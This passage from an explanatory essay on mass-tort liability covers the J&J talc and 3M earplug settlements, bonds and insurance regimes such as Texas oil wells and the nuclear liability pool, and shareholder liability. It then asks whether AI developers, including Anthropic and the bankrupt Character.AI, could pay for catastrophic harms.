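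Future claimants have more reason to regret the plan's failure, because it would have set money aside for them and their representative supported it. They can now sue one of the world's richest companies, but each will have to prove what caused her cancer, which the claimants in the test cases could not do.

J&J settled for less than Froum had estimated the week before. She had said that settling 93,000 suits would cost the company $10 billion to $12 billion, or at least $107,000 each. Her figure allowed for suits not yet filed, but even per claim, J&J agreed to pay about a third less than her low estimate. A woman voting on the Red River plan in 2024 could not have known that the judge would issue the July order. If she voted no because she thought her claim was strong, she took a reasonable gamble, but the plan would have protected her against the risk of losing.

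### Did the delay weaken the claims?

The bankruptcies held up the talc lawsuits for more than three years, as Insurance Journal notes. J&J had paid more than $2 billion over a single trial just before they began, and after they ended it held an order that threatened most of the ovarian cancer claims. J&J may have used bankruptcy to wait for better conditions.

The history of the expert evidence gives some support for this. In 2020 the federal judge then in charge allowed the claimants' main experts to testify, with limits. In December 2023 the federal courts clarified their rule on expert evidence, stressing that whoever calls an expert must show that the testimony is reliable. A new judge relied partly on that change in March 2024 when he let J&J challenge the experts again. If the first federal trials had taken place in 2022, the 2020 ruling would have applied, and a few large verdicts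 would have raised the price of settling all the other cases.

But claimants always had to prove the cause of each cancer, and J&J could have attacked that proof at any time, so the delay did not create the weakness that came out in July 2026. Not everything that happened during the delay helped the company, either. The WHO agency's classification of talc came out in that period, and the special master's recommendation in January 2026 shows that claimants could still win an argument about the science after the rule had changed. The bankruptcies probably deprived claimants of a favourable period in which to try cases, but it's impossible to know how many they would have won.

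The number of claims also more than doubled while J&J was in and out of bankruptcy, from about 38,000 to over 90,000. Publicity about a multibillion-dollar fund encourages people to file claims, and claiming from a fund costs much less than preparing for trial. If many of the new claims were weak, they lowered the average value of a claim. So the delay may have strengthened J&J's bargaining position, but it also made the settlement J&J wanted harder to reach.

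Only about half of women with ovarian cancer live five years after diagnosis, so many of the claimants will also have died during the wait, as claimants in Bestwall's bankruptcy did.

### 3M's earplugs

The manufacturer 3M tried to use bankruptcy in a similar way and failed. Its subsidiary Aearo developed earplugs that the US military bought for its troops, and more than 200,000 veterans and service members said the plugs had failed to protect their hearing. Aearo filed for bankruptcy in July 2022. Because Aearo was an existing company, 3M did not need a Texas split, but 3M gave it an uncapped funding promise much like Georgia-Pacific's and committed $1 billion for the claims.

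A month later the bankruptcy judge refused to stop the lawsuits against 3M itself. He dismissed Aearo's case in June 2023 because Aearo was financially healthy and had 3M's financial backing. In August 3M agreed to pay about $6 billion by 2029 if at least 98 per cent of claimants took part, and more than 99 per cent did.

The $1 billion was a starting commitment, as J&J's $2 billion had been, so bankruptcy would not necessarily have saved 3M $5 billion. Still, the cost of settling rose for 3M after the bankruptcy ended, but not for J&J. The most likely reason is their different records at trial. Earplug claimants had won 10 of 16 test trials, while J&J won most of its ovarian cancer trials and then got the causation order. Ending a bankruptcy restores the threat of trial, which strengthens claimants' bargaining position much more if they have been winning.

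J&J and 3M both obtained terms that should end nearly all the existing claims without a bankruptcy judge imposing them on anyone. This weakens the argument that only bankruptcy can settle a mass tort. The argument is stronger for people who are not ill yet. 3M stopped selling the earplugs in 2015, and damage from noise tends to appear fairly soon, so there were few future claimants. J&J sold talc powder in America until 2020, and some of the women who used it will not develop ovarian cancer for decades.

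## Insurance, bonds, pooled funds and shareholder liability: what has been tried

A woman who used talc powder for years may fall ill in 2045, and what she can collect will depend partly on how much money Johnson & Johnson has then. Legislators can reduce this uncertainty by requiring a company to have assets, a bond or insurance before it does something dangerous (a financial responsibility requirement). They can also make a whole industry contribute when one member has an accident, or let victims collect from shareholders once the company's money runs out. Governments have tried all of these, mostly for harms much smaller than a mass tort.

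### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

The safety programme described earlier costs $6 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1,000 million accident from 2 to 1 per cent. If the activity earns $25 million a year before care and liability, it is worth running, and worth more with the programme. A strictly liable firm with $100 million in assets would run it without the programme. The table applies the kinds of requirement that Shavell compared in 2005. Full cover means the firm's assets and insurance together reach $1,000 million.

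| Requirement | What the firm does | Yearly gain to society | Victims of an accident collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Runs without the programme | $5m | 10 cents per dollar |
| Assets of at least $601m | Cannot run | 0 | – |
| Full cover, and the insurer can check safety | Runs with the programme | $9m | Everything |
| Full cover, but the insurer cannot check safety | Runs without the programme | $5m | Everything |

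An insurer that can check whether the firm has the programme charges about $9 million a year less if it does, so the firm buys the programme. If the insurer can't check, it has to charge the same either way, and the firm doesn't buy the programme because it still has only its own money to protect. In that case victims gain because the insurer pays them, but accidents are as frequent as before.

Compulsory insurance can even make a firm less careful. A firm with $602 million would buy the programme if it had no insurance. Full cover costs it at least $4 million, which leaves it with less to lose than the $600 million threshold at which the programme is worth buying. If its insurer can't check, the firm drops the programme. Few firms are that close to the threshold. The danger is greater if the law requires every firm to buy insurance and doesn't let rich firms count their own assets, because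 the insurer then pays for harm that the firm would have paid for itself.

An asset minimum avoids this moral hazard, but it doesn't make firms that already meet it more careful, and it excludes poor firms whose work is worth having, like the one in the table. Shavell shows that the best minimum is always lower than the harm. A firm with $990 million already behaves almost as it should, so barring it would lose a useful business and prevent very little harm. The best minimum is higher if firms can easily raise more capital.

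Shavell also thinks these requirements tend to be undesirable when a firm endangers only its own customers, because customers who know of a risk will pay less for the product. That reasoning would not have applied to asbestos, because manufacturers concealed the danger.

How well insurance prevents harm depends largely on whether insurers monitor their clients. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) describes some insurers that enforced safety codes, audited their clients and paid for safety research. Others underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged clients to avoid liability by complying only on paper and hiding information. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than the insured company's customers, because the market does little to discourage those.

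### Oil wells in Texas

Texas became a good test of bonds in 2002, when it began to require one from every oil and gas producer. An old well can leak into groundwater unless someone plugs it with cement, and a producer that goes bankrupt may leave "orphan" wells for the state to plug. Most producers bought a surety bond, in which an insurer promises to pay the state up to a fixed sum if the producer fails to clean up. The insurer can then try to recover its money from the producer, so it has a strong reason to be careful about which producers it backs.

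*Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015) reports that producers with up to ten wells needed a $25,000 bond, and those with more than a hundred needed a $250,000 bond. Insurers typically charged 1 to 2.5 per cent of the bond each year, but could charge a risky producer 10 to 15 per cent or more. A firm with ten wells therefore typically paid $250 to $625 a year, but a risky one could pay $2,500 or more. Previously, most producers had avoided the bond by paying a fee of $100 a year.

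The change drove many small firms out. According to the *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, about 15 per cent of producers left in the year the rule took effect, compared with 9 per cent the year before. The share rose from about 17 to 28 per cent among the smallest fifth, which typically sold less than $27,000 of oil and gas a year, but stayed at 7 per cent among the largest fifth. Producers had to comply when they renewed their annual licences, in months the state had assigned, and the extra departures began and ended with that twelve-month cycle. A fall in the oil price is unlikely to have produced the same pattern.

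Producers that left the industry abandoned a total of about 16 wells a month before the rule covered them and about three a month afterwards. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23 per cent, and blowouts, in which drillers lose control of a well, fell by about 69 per cent. When Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison, the fall in blowouts was 51 per cent.

The evidence is strongest for orphan wells, because the bonds were mainly meant to prevent them and the drop came when the bonds took effect. For violations and blowouts, Boomhower counts from June 2001, when the legislature passed the law, nine months before anyone had to comply. The bond requirement caused those declines only if firms prepared early. However, the other rules Texas changed in those two years were mostly procedural, and the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) points out that violations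 fell among small drillers but not large ones. That fits the bond explanation, since large drillers already had plenty to lose.

Texas does not seem to have lost many useful firms. Boomhower (2019) reports in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* that the worst polluters were among those that left, and that much of the production moved to larger companies with better records. Small firms that stayed cut their output by about 5 per cent. Some of the lost production was so expensive that it may have done more harm than good.

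The bonds were still tiny compared with the harm. A producer with 200 wells had to post $250,000, or $1,250 a well, while plugging and cleaning up an orphan well cost the state about $14,300. Boomhower roughly estimates the total damage at $120,000 a well, nearly all of it from the risk to groundwater. A bond pays only up to its face value, but insurers' screening seems to have reduced accidents that cost far more, such as blowouts, which can run to tens of millions of dollars.

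Small bonds also give owners a reason to sell ageing wells to financially weak buyers. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, a 2026 working paper by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, followed wells in Texas and three other states from 1992 to 2023. Idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Small firms keep some old wells producing for longer, but that cannot explain this gap, because idle wells produce nothing. Bonds on federal land averaged $3,873 a well in 2023, about 5 per cent of the estimated clean-up cost, according to the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense. A bond for the full cost would remove most of the gain from such sales, because the buyer would have to provide the same money.

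### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Underground fuel tanks are a test of how insurance works when insurers can observe the risk. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) explain in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that fines alone work badly for small petrol stations, which can escape a large fine by declaring bankruptcy. Federal rules issued in 1988 therefore required tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak.

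Michigan, Illinois and Indiana let tank owners meet the rule by joining a state fund. The funds charged a flat fee, typically $100 a tank each year, and got most of their money from a fuel tax, so a rusting steel tank cost no more to cover than a new one. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and required tank owners to buy private insurance from July 1995.

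Private insurers charged according to risk. One large insurer's yearly premium ran from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost at most about $3,000 more than a single-walled one and saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, at present value.

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states over 14 years. After Michigan switched, the share of its tanks that leaked fell by more than 20 per cent relative to the other two states. The paper estimates that this prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up. Owners had started to close or replace old tanks before they leaked.

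A privately insured owner has some reason to hide a leak, since reporting one raises the premium by 10 to 20 per cent. Yin and colleagues doubt that many did, because regulators check for leaks when a tank closes, buyers test the soil before buying a site, and the fine for not reporting is $11,000 a day. Some other change in Michigan after 1995 is harder to rule out as an explanation, because only one state switched. The study also compares insurance priced by risk with insurance at a flat price, so it can't show whether insured owners are more careful than uninsured ones.

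Fuel tanks are unusually well suited to insurance. An insurer can easily check a tank's age and construction, and leaks are common enough for it to estimate the risk and set premiums. The average leak cost $125,000 to clean up, an eighth of the required $1 million in cover. Insurers have much less data on accidents that have never happened, and a $1 million policy would cover little of the victims' losses if a leak ruined a town's water supply.

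### The American nuclear pool

Nuclear accidents are too rare and potentially too expensive for private insurance alone to cover. The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, caps the industry's liability and specifies in advance who will pay up to the cap. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of coverage for all large commercial reactors now operating.

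The owner of each US nuclear power site must buy $500 million of private insurance, the most the market offers. In 2025 this cost about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If the damage from an accident exceeds that coverage, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay into this second layer only after an accident. It can raise about $15 billion, and a 5 per cent surcharge brings the total from both layers to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether victims get more.

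In return, reactor owners take on all liability to the public for nuclear damage and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release. But no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in one year, so collecting the full amount would take between six and seven years.

No accident has yet reached the second layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million. The insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. This help came far sooner than people with claims against a bankrupt company can expect, but the last of the lawsuits didn't end until 2003.

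The pool is better at compensating victims than at giving each owner a reason to be careful. Suppose an accident does $10 billion of harm. Insurers pay the first $500 million and each of the 95 reactors pays $100 million, so the owner of the reactor that failed pays 1 per cent of the harm. A precaution that cut the yearly chance of this accident by one in 10,000 would be worth $1 million a year to the public, but would save that owner only $10,000 a year in expected charges. The owner has a much stronger reason to protect the reactor itself, because if losing it would cost $5 billion, the same precaution would save the owner an expected $500,000 a year.

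Reactor owners have reason to watch one another, since an accident anywhere could cost them $158 million for every reactor they run. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up an organisation that inspects its members' plants. Sharing the cost of accidents may have encouraged this, although the companies also feared tougher regulation and a public that had turned against nuclear power.

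### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of the Act call the cap a subsidy, because the industry pays nothing towards harm above it. Supporters reply that the Act gives victims a more certain source of money than ordinary lawsuits would, at little cost to the taxpayer. Both can be right, because free insurance against a disaster may cost the government nothing for decades and still be valuable to the companies that receive it.

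The liability cap's value depends on the chance of a very large accident, which nobody knows. Suppose a disaster would cause $100 billion in damage above the cap. If each reactor had a one in a million chance of such a disaster each year, the cap would be worth $100,000 a year per reactor. If the chance were one in 10,000, it would be worth $10 million.

This calculation compares the capped industry with one that could pay for all the harm from an accident. Without the Act, an owner could put each reactor in a separate subsidiary with few other assets, and victims might collect much less than $16.3 billion. In that case, the Act makes the industry pay more after a large accident. But the industry considers the liability limits essential for building new reactors, which is hard to reconcile with their being worth little to it.

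The subsidy is clearest for reactors that generate less than 100 megawatts. They carry at most $74 million of liability insurance and contribute nothing to the pool. The federal government pays for harm above the insurance, up to a total of $560 million.

### Fukushima

Japanese law makes the operator of a nuclear plant liable without limit, however careful the operator was. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused releases from three reactors at Tokyo Electric Power's (TEPCO) Fukushima Daiichi plant. Damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. TEPCO's market value just before the accident was about $40 billion. The law also required operators to arrange cover in advance, but only for ¥120 billion, then about $1.5 billion. The government had to pay even that amount, because private insurance excluded earthquakes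 and tsunamis.

The government kept TEPCO out of bankruptcy, partly because the company's bondholders ranked ahead of the victims. It created a fund to advance the compensation, and in 2012 it put ¥1 trillion into TEPCO and took control. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear companies are repaying the advances over several decades, largely out of their customers' electricity bills, and taxpayers bear the interest. TEPCO's shareholders lost most of their money but kept their shares. Japan ended up with something like the American pool, but had to design it after the accident.

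US law would cap liability for a similar accident at three American reactors at $47.8 billion, because every reactor owner would owe the retrospective charge three times. That cap is about half the damage at Fukushima. Japan's unlimited liability entitled victims to more, but the company could pay only about $40 billion itself, and the rest depended on the government's willingness to step in.

Unlimited liability also did not make TEPCO careful enough. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach almost 16 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi site, but its managers asked for more study before building defences. We can't tell from one accident how unlimited liability affected Japan's other operators. But TEPCO was worth $40 billion, so liability beyond that amount could have added little to its incentive to prevent an accident.

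### Making shareholders pay

In 1991 Hansmann and Kraakman proposed that when a company can't pay its tort victims in full, each shareholder should owe part of the shortfall in proportion to their shares. Ordinary lenders could not collect from shareholders this way. The harm at TEPCO was $90 billion and the company was worth $40 billion, so under this rule an investor with $10,000 of shares would have lost that $10,000 and owed about $12,500 more.

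The proposal would matter most inside corporate groups. In the earlier example of the chemical leak, the parent would owe the entire $950 million shortfall. In public companies, shareholders' possible liability would lower the share price when managers took on risks of harm the company could not pay for. This would give managers a reason to avoid those risks before anyone was hurt.

Easterbrook and Fischel defend limited liability largely by considering what would happen if any shareholder could owe all of a company's debts. The richest shareholders would end up paying, so investors would have to find out how rich the others were, and the same share would be worth less to a rich buyer than to a poor one.

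Proportional liability answers much of this objection, because what an investor owes no longer depends on what the other shareholders can pay. But it does not make it easier for a small investor to supervise a chemical plant, and a share is still worth more to someone who could never pay their part of the damages.

Easterbrook and Fischel also accept that their argument is weaker when the shareholder is another company. Making a parent company pay puts nobody's house at risk, and the parent's own shareholders can still diversify. They worry that companies without rich parents would gain an advantage and take over the dangerous work. This could happen, but after the Exxon Valdez spill the major oil companies carried more of their own crude in US waters, despite the heavier liability. There is a good case for extending liability to parent companies first.

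Collecting from the shareholders of a public company would be much harder. A large company may have a million shareholders in dozens of countries, many of them beyond the reach of an American court, and suing a shareholder who owes $40 would cost more than the debt. A law could exempt small debts or require brokers to collect them.

A more serious problem is that investors could avoid the liability. The law professor Joseph Grundfest argued in 1992 that shares would move to investors who could not be made to pay, such as offshore funds with little money of their own. Other investors could buy contracts that followed the share price without carrying the liability. Legislators could treat the holders of these contracts as shareholders, but the financial industry would have every reason to invent new contracts that the law did not cover.

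The law would also have to decide which shareholders owe the money. If it charges whoever holds the shares when a court gives judgment, investors can sell to someone with no money as soon as trouble appears. Charging those who held them when the harm began would leave asbestos victims looking for people who owned shares in the 1960s. Hansmann and Kraakman would charge whoever holds the shares when victims sue, when managers learn that claims are very likely, or when the company dissolves, whichever comes first.

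### California and the banks

California had a similar rule from its early years as a state until 1931, making shareholders personally liable for their proportion of a company's debts, including debts to lenders. Large companies still grew there, and investors traded their shares. The economist Mark Weinstein found no sign that share prices rose when the state adopted limited liability. This is good evidence that public companies can exist without limited liability, but weak evidence about mass torts. Shareholders in a healthy company had little reason to expect to pay under the old rule, so abolishing it would hardly have changed the share price.

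Banks are a better test because so many failed. From 1863, shareholders in US national banks had double liability. If the bank failed, the holder of a share with a face value of $100 could owe up to another $100. Most states had similar rules for their own banks. In a 1992 history of the system, Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller found that receivers collected about half of what they demanded from shareholders.

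Double liability seems to have made banks safer. Richard Grossman found that banks in states with the rule took fewer risks than banks elsewhere, except in periods of widespread distress. A later study of the Great Depression by Aldunate, Jenter, Korteweg and Koudijs compared neighbouring states and found that banks did better where shareholders had extra liability. The two studies disagree about crises, but neither suggests that the rule made banking impossible. Congress began to remove it in 1933, when federal deposit insurance was introduced and many shareholders had just lost their savings and then been billed under the rule.

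Double liability was fairly easy to enforce because a single official could collect for all of a failed bank's creditors, from a list of shareholders who often lived nearby. Shareholders also knew the most they could owe, which was the face value of their shares, but this cap limited what creditors could get. If a bank's shares had a face value of $1 million, its shareholders could owe at most another $1 million, and at the usual rate of collection they would have paid about half of it.

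Hansmann and Kraakman's version has no fixed maximum, so it can cover much larger harms. Suppose a company worth $100 billion makes up 1 per cent of each shareholder's wealth. If it did $300 billion of harm, its shareholders would lose 3 per cent of their wealth, which most could pay. At $10 trillion, they would lose everything. Collection would fail well before that point, because shareholders would all have to sell their other investments at once and prices would collapse.

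## Whether AI developers could pay for the harm they might cause

Shareholder liability matters only once a company's own money has run out, and the largest AI developers have a lot of money. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from a stock-market filing that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

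Four of the biggest settlements described earlier, over talc, earplugs, OxyContin and Kerr-McGee's old sites, total about $24 billion. Anthropic could pay all four with a sixth of its liquidity. Paying for damage on the scale of Fukushima, more than $90 billion, would use up most of that liquidity.

### Cash, commitments and market value

Victims could probably collect less than $146.6 billion, because lenders often have the right to refuse further credit when a borrower gets into serious trouble, and because Anthropic has other bills to pay. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Half the total is due by the end of 2030, according to 吕's *Anthropic更新招股书* (2026), an article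 for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. About $214 billion of the total either depends on conditions, such as a partner raising the money to build a data centre, or comes with a right to cancel.

While customers keep buying, revenue can cover many of these bills. After a disaster it might not, and suppliers would then compete with victims for the money that was left. A bankrupt company can reject a contract, but the supplier can usually claim damages as an unsecured creditor, with the same priority as someone the company injured. Suppose a developer has $100 billion left and owes victims $200 billion. If the victims were the only creditors, they would get 50 cents on the dollar. If suppliers had valid claims for another $300 billion, everyone would get 20 cents. The suppliers' claims would be smaller if they rented their computers to someone else, but that would be hard if the disaster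 had frightened customers away from AI in general.

Market value is much larger but much less reliable. In early November, investors were considering a value of about $1.5 trillion for Anthropic, down from about $2 trillion, according to 吕. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had reportedly lowered its own target from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Anthropic's figure is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so most of it reflects profits that investors expect in the future.

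A court can't seize profits that a company hasn't made yet. The company can raise cash by selling new shares, but only while investors still expect those profits. If its business is worth $1.5 trillion and it owes $100 billion in damages, it can raise the money by selling new investors a fifteenth of the company. If the disaster has cut the value of the business to $75 billion, nobody will put in $100 billion, because even the entire company would be worth less than that.

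An AI developer's value could fall that far quickly. A government might order it to switch off the model that caused the harm, and customers might leave before any court had decided who was to blame. Trout points out that AI start-ups own mostly algorithms, brands and know-how, which often sell for little when a company fails, and that their staff can leave for a rival because California does not enforce non-compete clauses. Companies with other large businesses are less exposed to such a fall. Johnson & Johnson's earnings barely depended on baby powder, and Google could still sell advertising if it lost its AI models.

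### Three bands of harm

The US Department of Transportation has valued each prevented death at about $13 million when weighing the benefits of safety measures. At that value, a million deaths would be a loss of $13 trillion, more than any company is worth and nearly nine times Anthropic's reported valuation. Courts don't use this figure to set damages, and awards for a death vary widely. But even at $1.5 million a death, the damages would equal Anthropic's entire valuation before the disaster.

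The table sorts harms by what a developer with finances like Anthropic's could do about them. The boundaries are rough.

| Size of the harm | What happens to the developer | What victims collect |
|---|---|---|
| Up to tens of billions of dollars | It pays from cash, insurance and new shares, and survives | Usually the full award, in the end |
| From roughly $100 billion to many trillions | It probably goes bankrupt | Anything from most of the award to a cent on the dollar or less |
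| Enough to destroy the courts, the financial system or humanity | It may no longer exist, or nobody may be left to sue it | Nothing |

The upper limit of the first band depends on whether the business survives as well as on the size of the damages. A developer whose customers stay might pay several hundred billion dollars over time, while one whose customers leave might fail if it owed $50 billion.

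A million deaths would fall in the middle band. Covid-19 killed several million people and the courts kept working, so a bankruptcy judge could still divide up the developer's assets. If those assets came to $150 billion, victims with $13 trillion in claims would get about 1 cent on the dollar. The harm would still be uninsurable, meaning so large that no company or private insurer could pay for it.

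In the last band, the threat of a lawsuit does not deter developers. Some of the experts Trout cites think advanced AI could cause human extinction. He expects precautions against smaller catastrophes to reduce that danger too, to the extent that the two kinds of disaster are linked.

### Trout's $20 billion test

In December 2025 Trout asked whether the leading developers could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion. He chose that figure because it appears to be about the most private insurers could cover for one company. Using data mostly from mid-2025, he found that Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, since each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to raise the money from investors.

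Limited liability protects Elon Musk like any other shareholder of xAI, so his fortune would help victims only if he chose to put more of it into the company or a court held him liable for his own wrongdoing. Trout was therefore too generous in considering xAI safer than the other start-ups partly because the world's richest man backed it.

Trout's figures for Anthropic, about $2 billion in annualized revenue and a value of about $60 billion, are badly out of date. A $20 billion liability is now little more than one quarter's revenue and about a seventh of its liquidity, so Anthropic should be able to pay it without raising money. A $200 billion liability would be much harder to pay, and nothing about AI suggests that the harm will stay within what insurers can cover.

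Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that a lack of assets is not the main reason these companies are too careless about catastrophes. He doubts that Sam Altman and Musk, the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI, would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, in case of a major accident.

Trout attributes this to competition. A developer has a good commercial reason to stop its model inventing facts, because that will win customers. Research into rare disasters brings in few customers and may take years, while a start-up that falls behind its rivals can lose its investors within months. He cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts said that safety research should get more priority. He also points to reports that leading companies had rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or run them only after releasing a model.

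The thought experiment about cash is only a hunch, and OpenAI's and xAI's boards might watch a reserve of $80 billion more closely than he expects. But TEPCO had about $40 billion to lose and still put off building higher tsunami defences. In earlier models, a firm takes more care when it has more to lose, but that requires its managers to take the danger seriously.

Trout favours compulsory insurance. His employer underwrites AI risk and could gain from such a requirement, but it did not fund the work. His finding about assets goes somewhat against his employer's interest, because developers' inability to pay is a standard argument for making them insure.

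### What insurers cover

At the start of 2026, ordinary business insurance probably covered most of the harm AI had caused so far, such as losses from invented facts or copyright infringement. Trout explains that a general liability policy might pay if AI built into a physical product injured someone, and that a few cyber policies might pay if a carelessly built AI agent made a data breach worse. Hardly any policies mentioned AI, which often helps the policyholder because courts tend to interpret unclear policies against the insurer.

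Insurers had started to add exclusions as AI losses grew. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, was preparing general liability exclusions for generative AI. If many insurers adopt these exclusions, developers could lose cover for everyday accidents as well as disasters.

Insurers already offered very little cover for disasters. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Policies also cap what the insurer pays for each wrongful act. If the cap is $5 million and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million for all 50 combined.

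Insurers could not solve the problem by writing bigger policies either. American property and casualty insurers had about $1.1 trillion in combined surplus capital, according to Trout. That is about a twelfth of the $13 trillion loss from a million deaths, and insurers also need that money to cover hurricanes, fires and car crashes.

A developer can instead insure itself by setting money aside or by creating an insurer that it owns, known as a captive. Such a reserve can help victims if the developer cannot easily spend it on computer chips. But the money comes from the developer, so victims still depend on a single company's wealth unless the captive buys cover from outside insurers.

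### Character.AI

Character.AI let people chat with AI characters, most of which other users had created. Investors valued the company at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). In August 2024 its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to their old employer, Google, with dozens of colleagues, in a deal that cost Google $2.7 billion.

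That October Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google. She blamed the company's chatbots for the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide after long and intimate conversations with them. Other families then sued, saying their teenage children had killed or harmed themselves after using the service, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

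The company filed for Chapter 11 on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. The bankruptcy papers show that the company was also losing a lot of cash, so the lawsuits were not the only cause (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*).

In early December, Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.ai's platform with a bid of more than $32 million, according to Character.ai's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of that bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay another $20 million for a licence and some other assets. Together, the cash comes to about $2 for each of the platform's 21 million user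 accounts, before the bankruptcy lawyers take their fees. The judge is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

Garcia settled her case, and the court dismissed it in October 2026, according to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026). It is unclear how much she received or whether Google paid any of it.

If the judge approves the sale on the company's terms, people whose claims are still open will have no right to the platform's future earnings. The company is asking to sell its assets free and clear of claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November also required a court finding that the buyer is not liable for users' earlier interactions with the chatbots, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). These claimants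 would be left with a share of the sale money, any insurance the company has, and the chance to sue someone else.

People injured by the service also benefit from a higher sale price. Jones reports that a group of state attorneys general has asked the judge to exclude sensitive user data, and the models trained on it, from the sale. That would protect the children who confided in the chatbots, but a buyer would pay less for what remained, leaving less money for injured people to share.

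The Google deal gave the families a far richer defendant, provided they could show that Google itself had done something wrong. But the deal may also have moved money out of their reach. The $2.7 billion could have paid for many awards if it had stayed in the company, but creditors generally could not recover whatever went to shareholders. The deal need not have been an attempt to avoid lawsuits, since Google's obvious aim was to hire Shazeer and his colleagues. Two years later, the assets they left behind were worth less than 2 per cent of what Google had paid.

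Creditors could try to recover any payout to shareholders as a fraudulent transfer. But they would probably need a state law with a longer time limit, because the Bankruptcy Code's two-year lookback period starts only on 12 October 2024, about ten weeks after the companies announced the deal.

### Where risk may sit with less money

Character.AI built and ran its own service, so the families knew which company to sue. Suing would be harder after an open-weight release, in which a developer publishes the numbers that make up a model so anyone can run and change it. Someone who removes the safeguards and uses the model to cause a disaster will almost never have enough money to pay for the harm. Victims would have to sue the developer and persuade a court that it was responsible for what a stranger did with its model. Even if they won, a small developer might have little money, and a foreign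 one might keep its assets where an American judgment is hard to enforce.

A small company that builds a service on a large developer's model may also be unable to pay for the harm it causes. If the company has $2 million and its service does $500 million of harm, it can pay for less than 0.5% of that harm. The developer's contract may require the small company to bear all the losses, but the victims didn't sign it and can still sue the developer if the developer was at fault. Like an oil company that hires tankers, the developer has more reason to choose its customers carefully when courts are more likely to make it pay for their accidents.

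Developers and their customers may do these things without wishing to avoid liability. Researchers benefit from open models, and most companies are small, so most companies that use someone else's model are small too. The harm from a badly run service may also be small enough for ordinary insurance to cover.

Trout's figures for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon describe whole corporate groups, so they have the same weakness that LoPucki saw in White's balance sheets. A group worth trillions could deliberately train and run its most dangerous model in a subsidiary with $1 billion and keep the rest of its assets elsewhere. Knowing what victims could collect would require knowing which company in the group trains the model, which one sells access to it and how much each owns.

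## Proposals for making liability reach AI catastrophes

Suppose an AI developer's model releases carry a 10 per cent chance each year of an accident that does $100 million of harm, and a 0.01 per cent chance of a catastrophe that does $10 trillion. The developer can pay at most $200 billion. The accidents cost an expected $10 million a year, which the developer pays in full. The catastrophe costs an expected $1 billion a year, but because the developer can lose only its $200 billion, its own expected loss from a catastrophe is $20 million a year. Other people bear the remaining $980 million a year.

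### Charging for near misses

Nobody can collect full damages for the worst catastrophes after they happen. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) therefore argues that courts should make a developer pay for the risk of catastrophe when its system does lesser harm in a way that could easily have been much worse. The developer would pay punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss in order to punish and deter.

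In the example, an accident happens about once every ten years, so the developer would have to pay ten years of the missing cost, or $9.8 billion, for each one. That is 98 times the $100 million the victims would receive as compensation. The developer would then expect to pay the full $1.01 billion a year that its practice costs other people, and would continue only if the practice was worth more than that.

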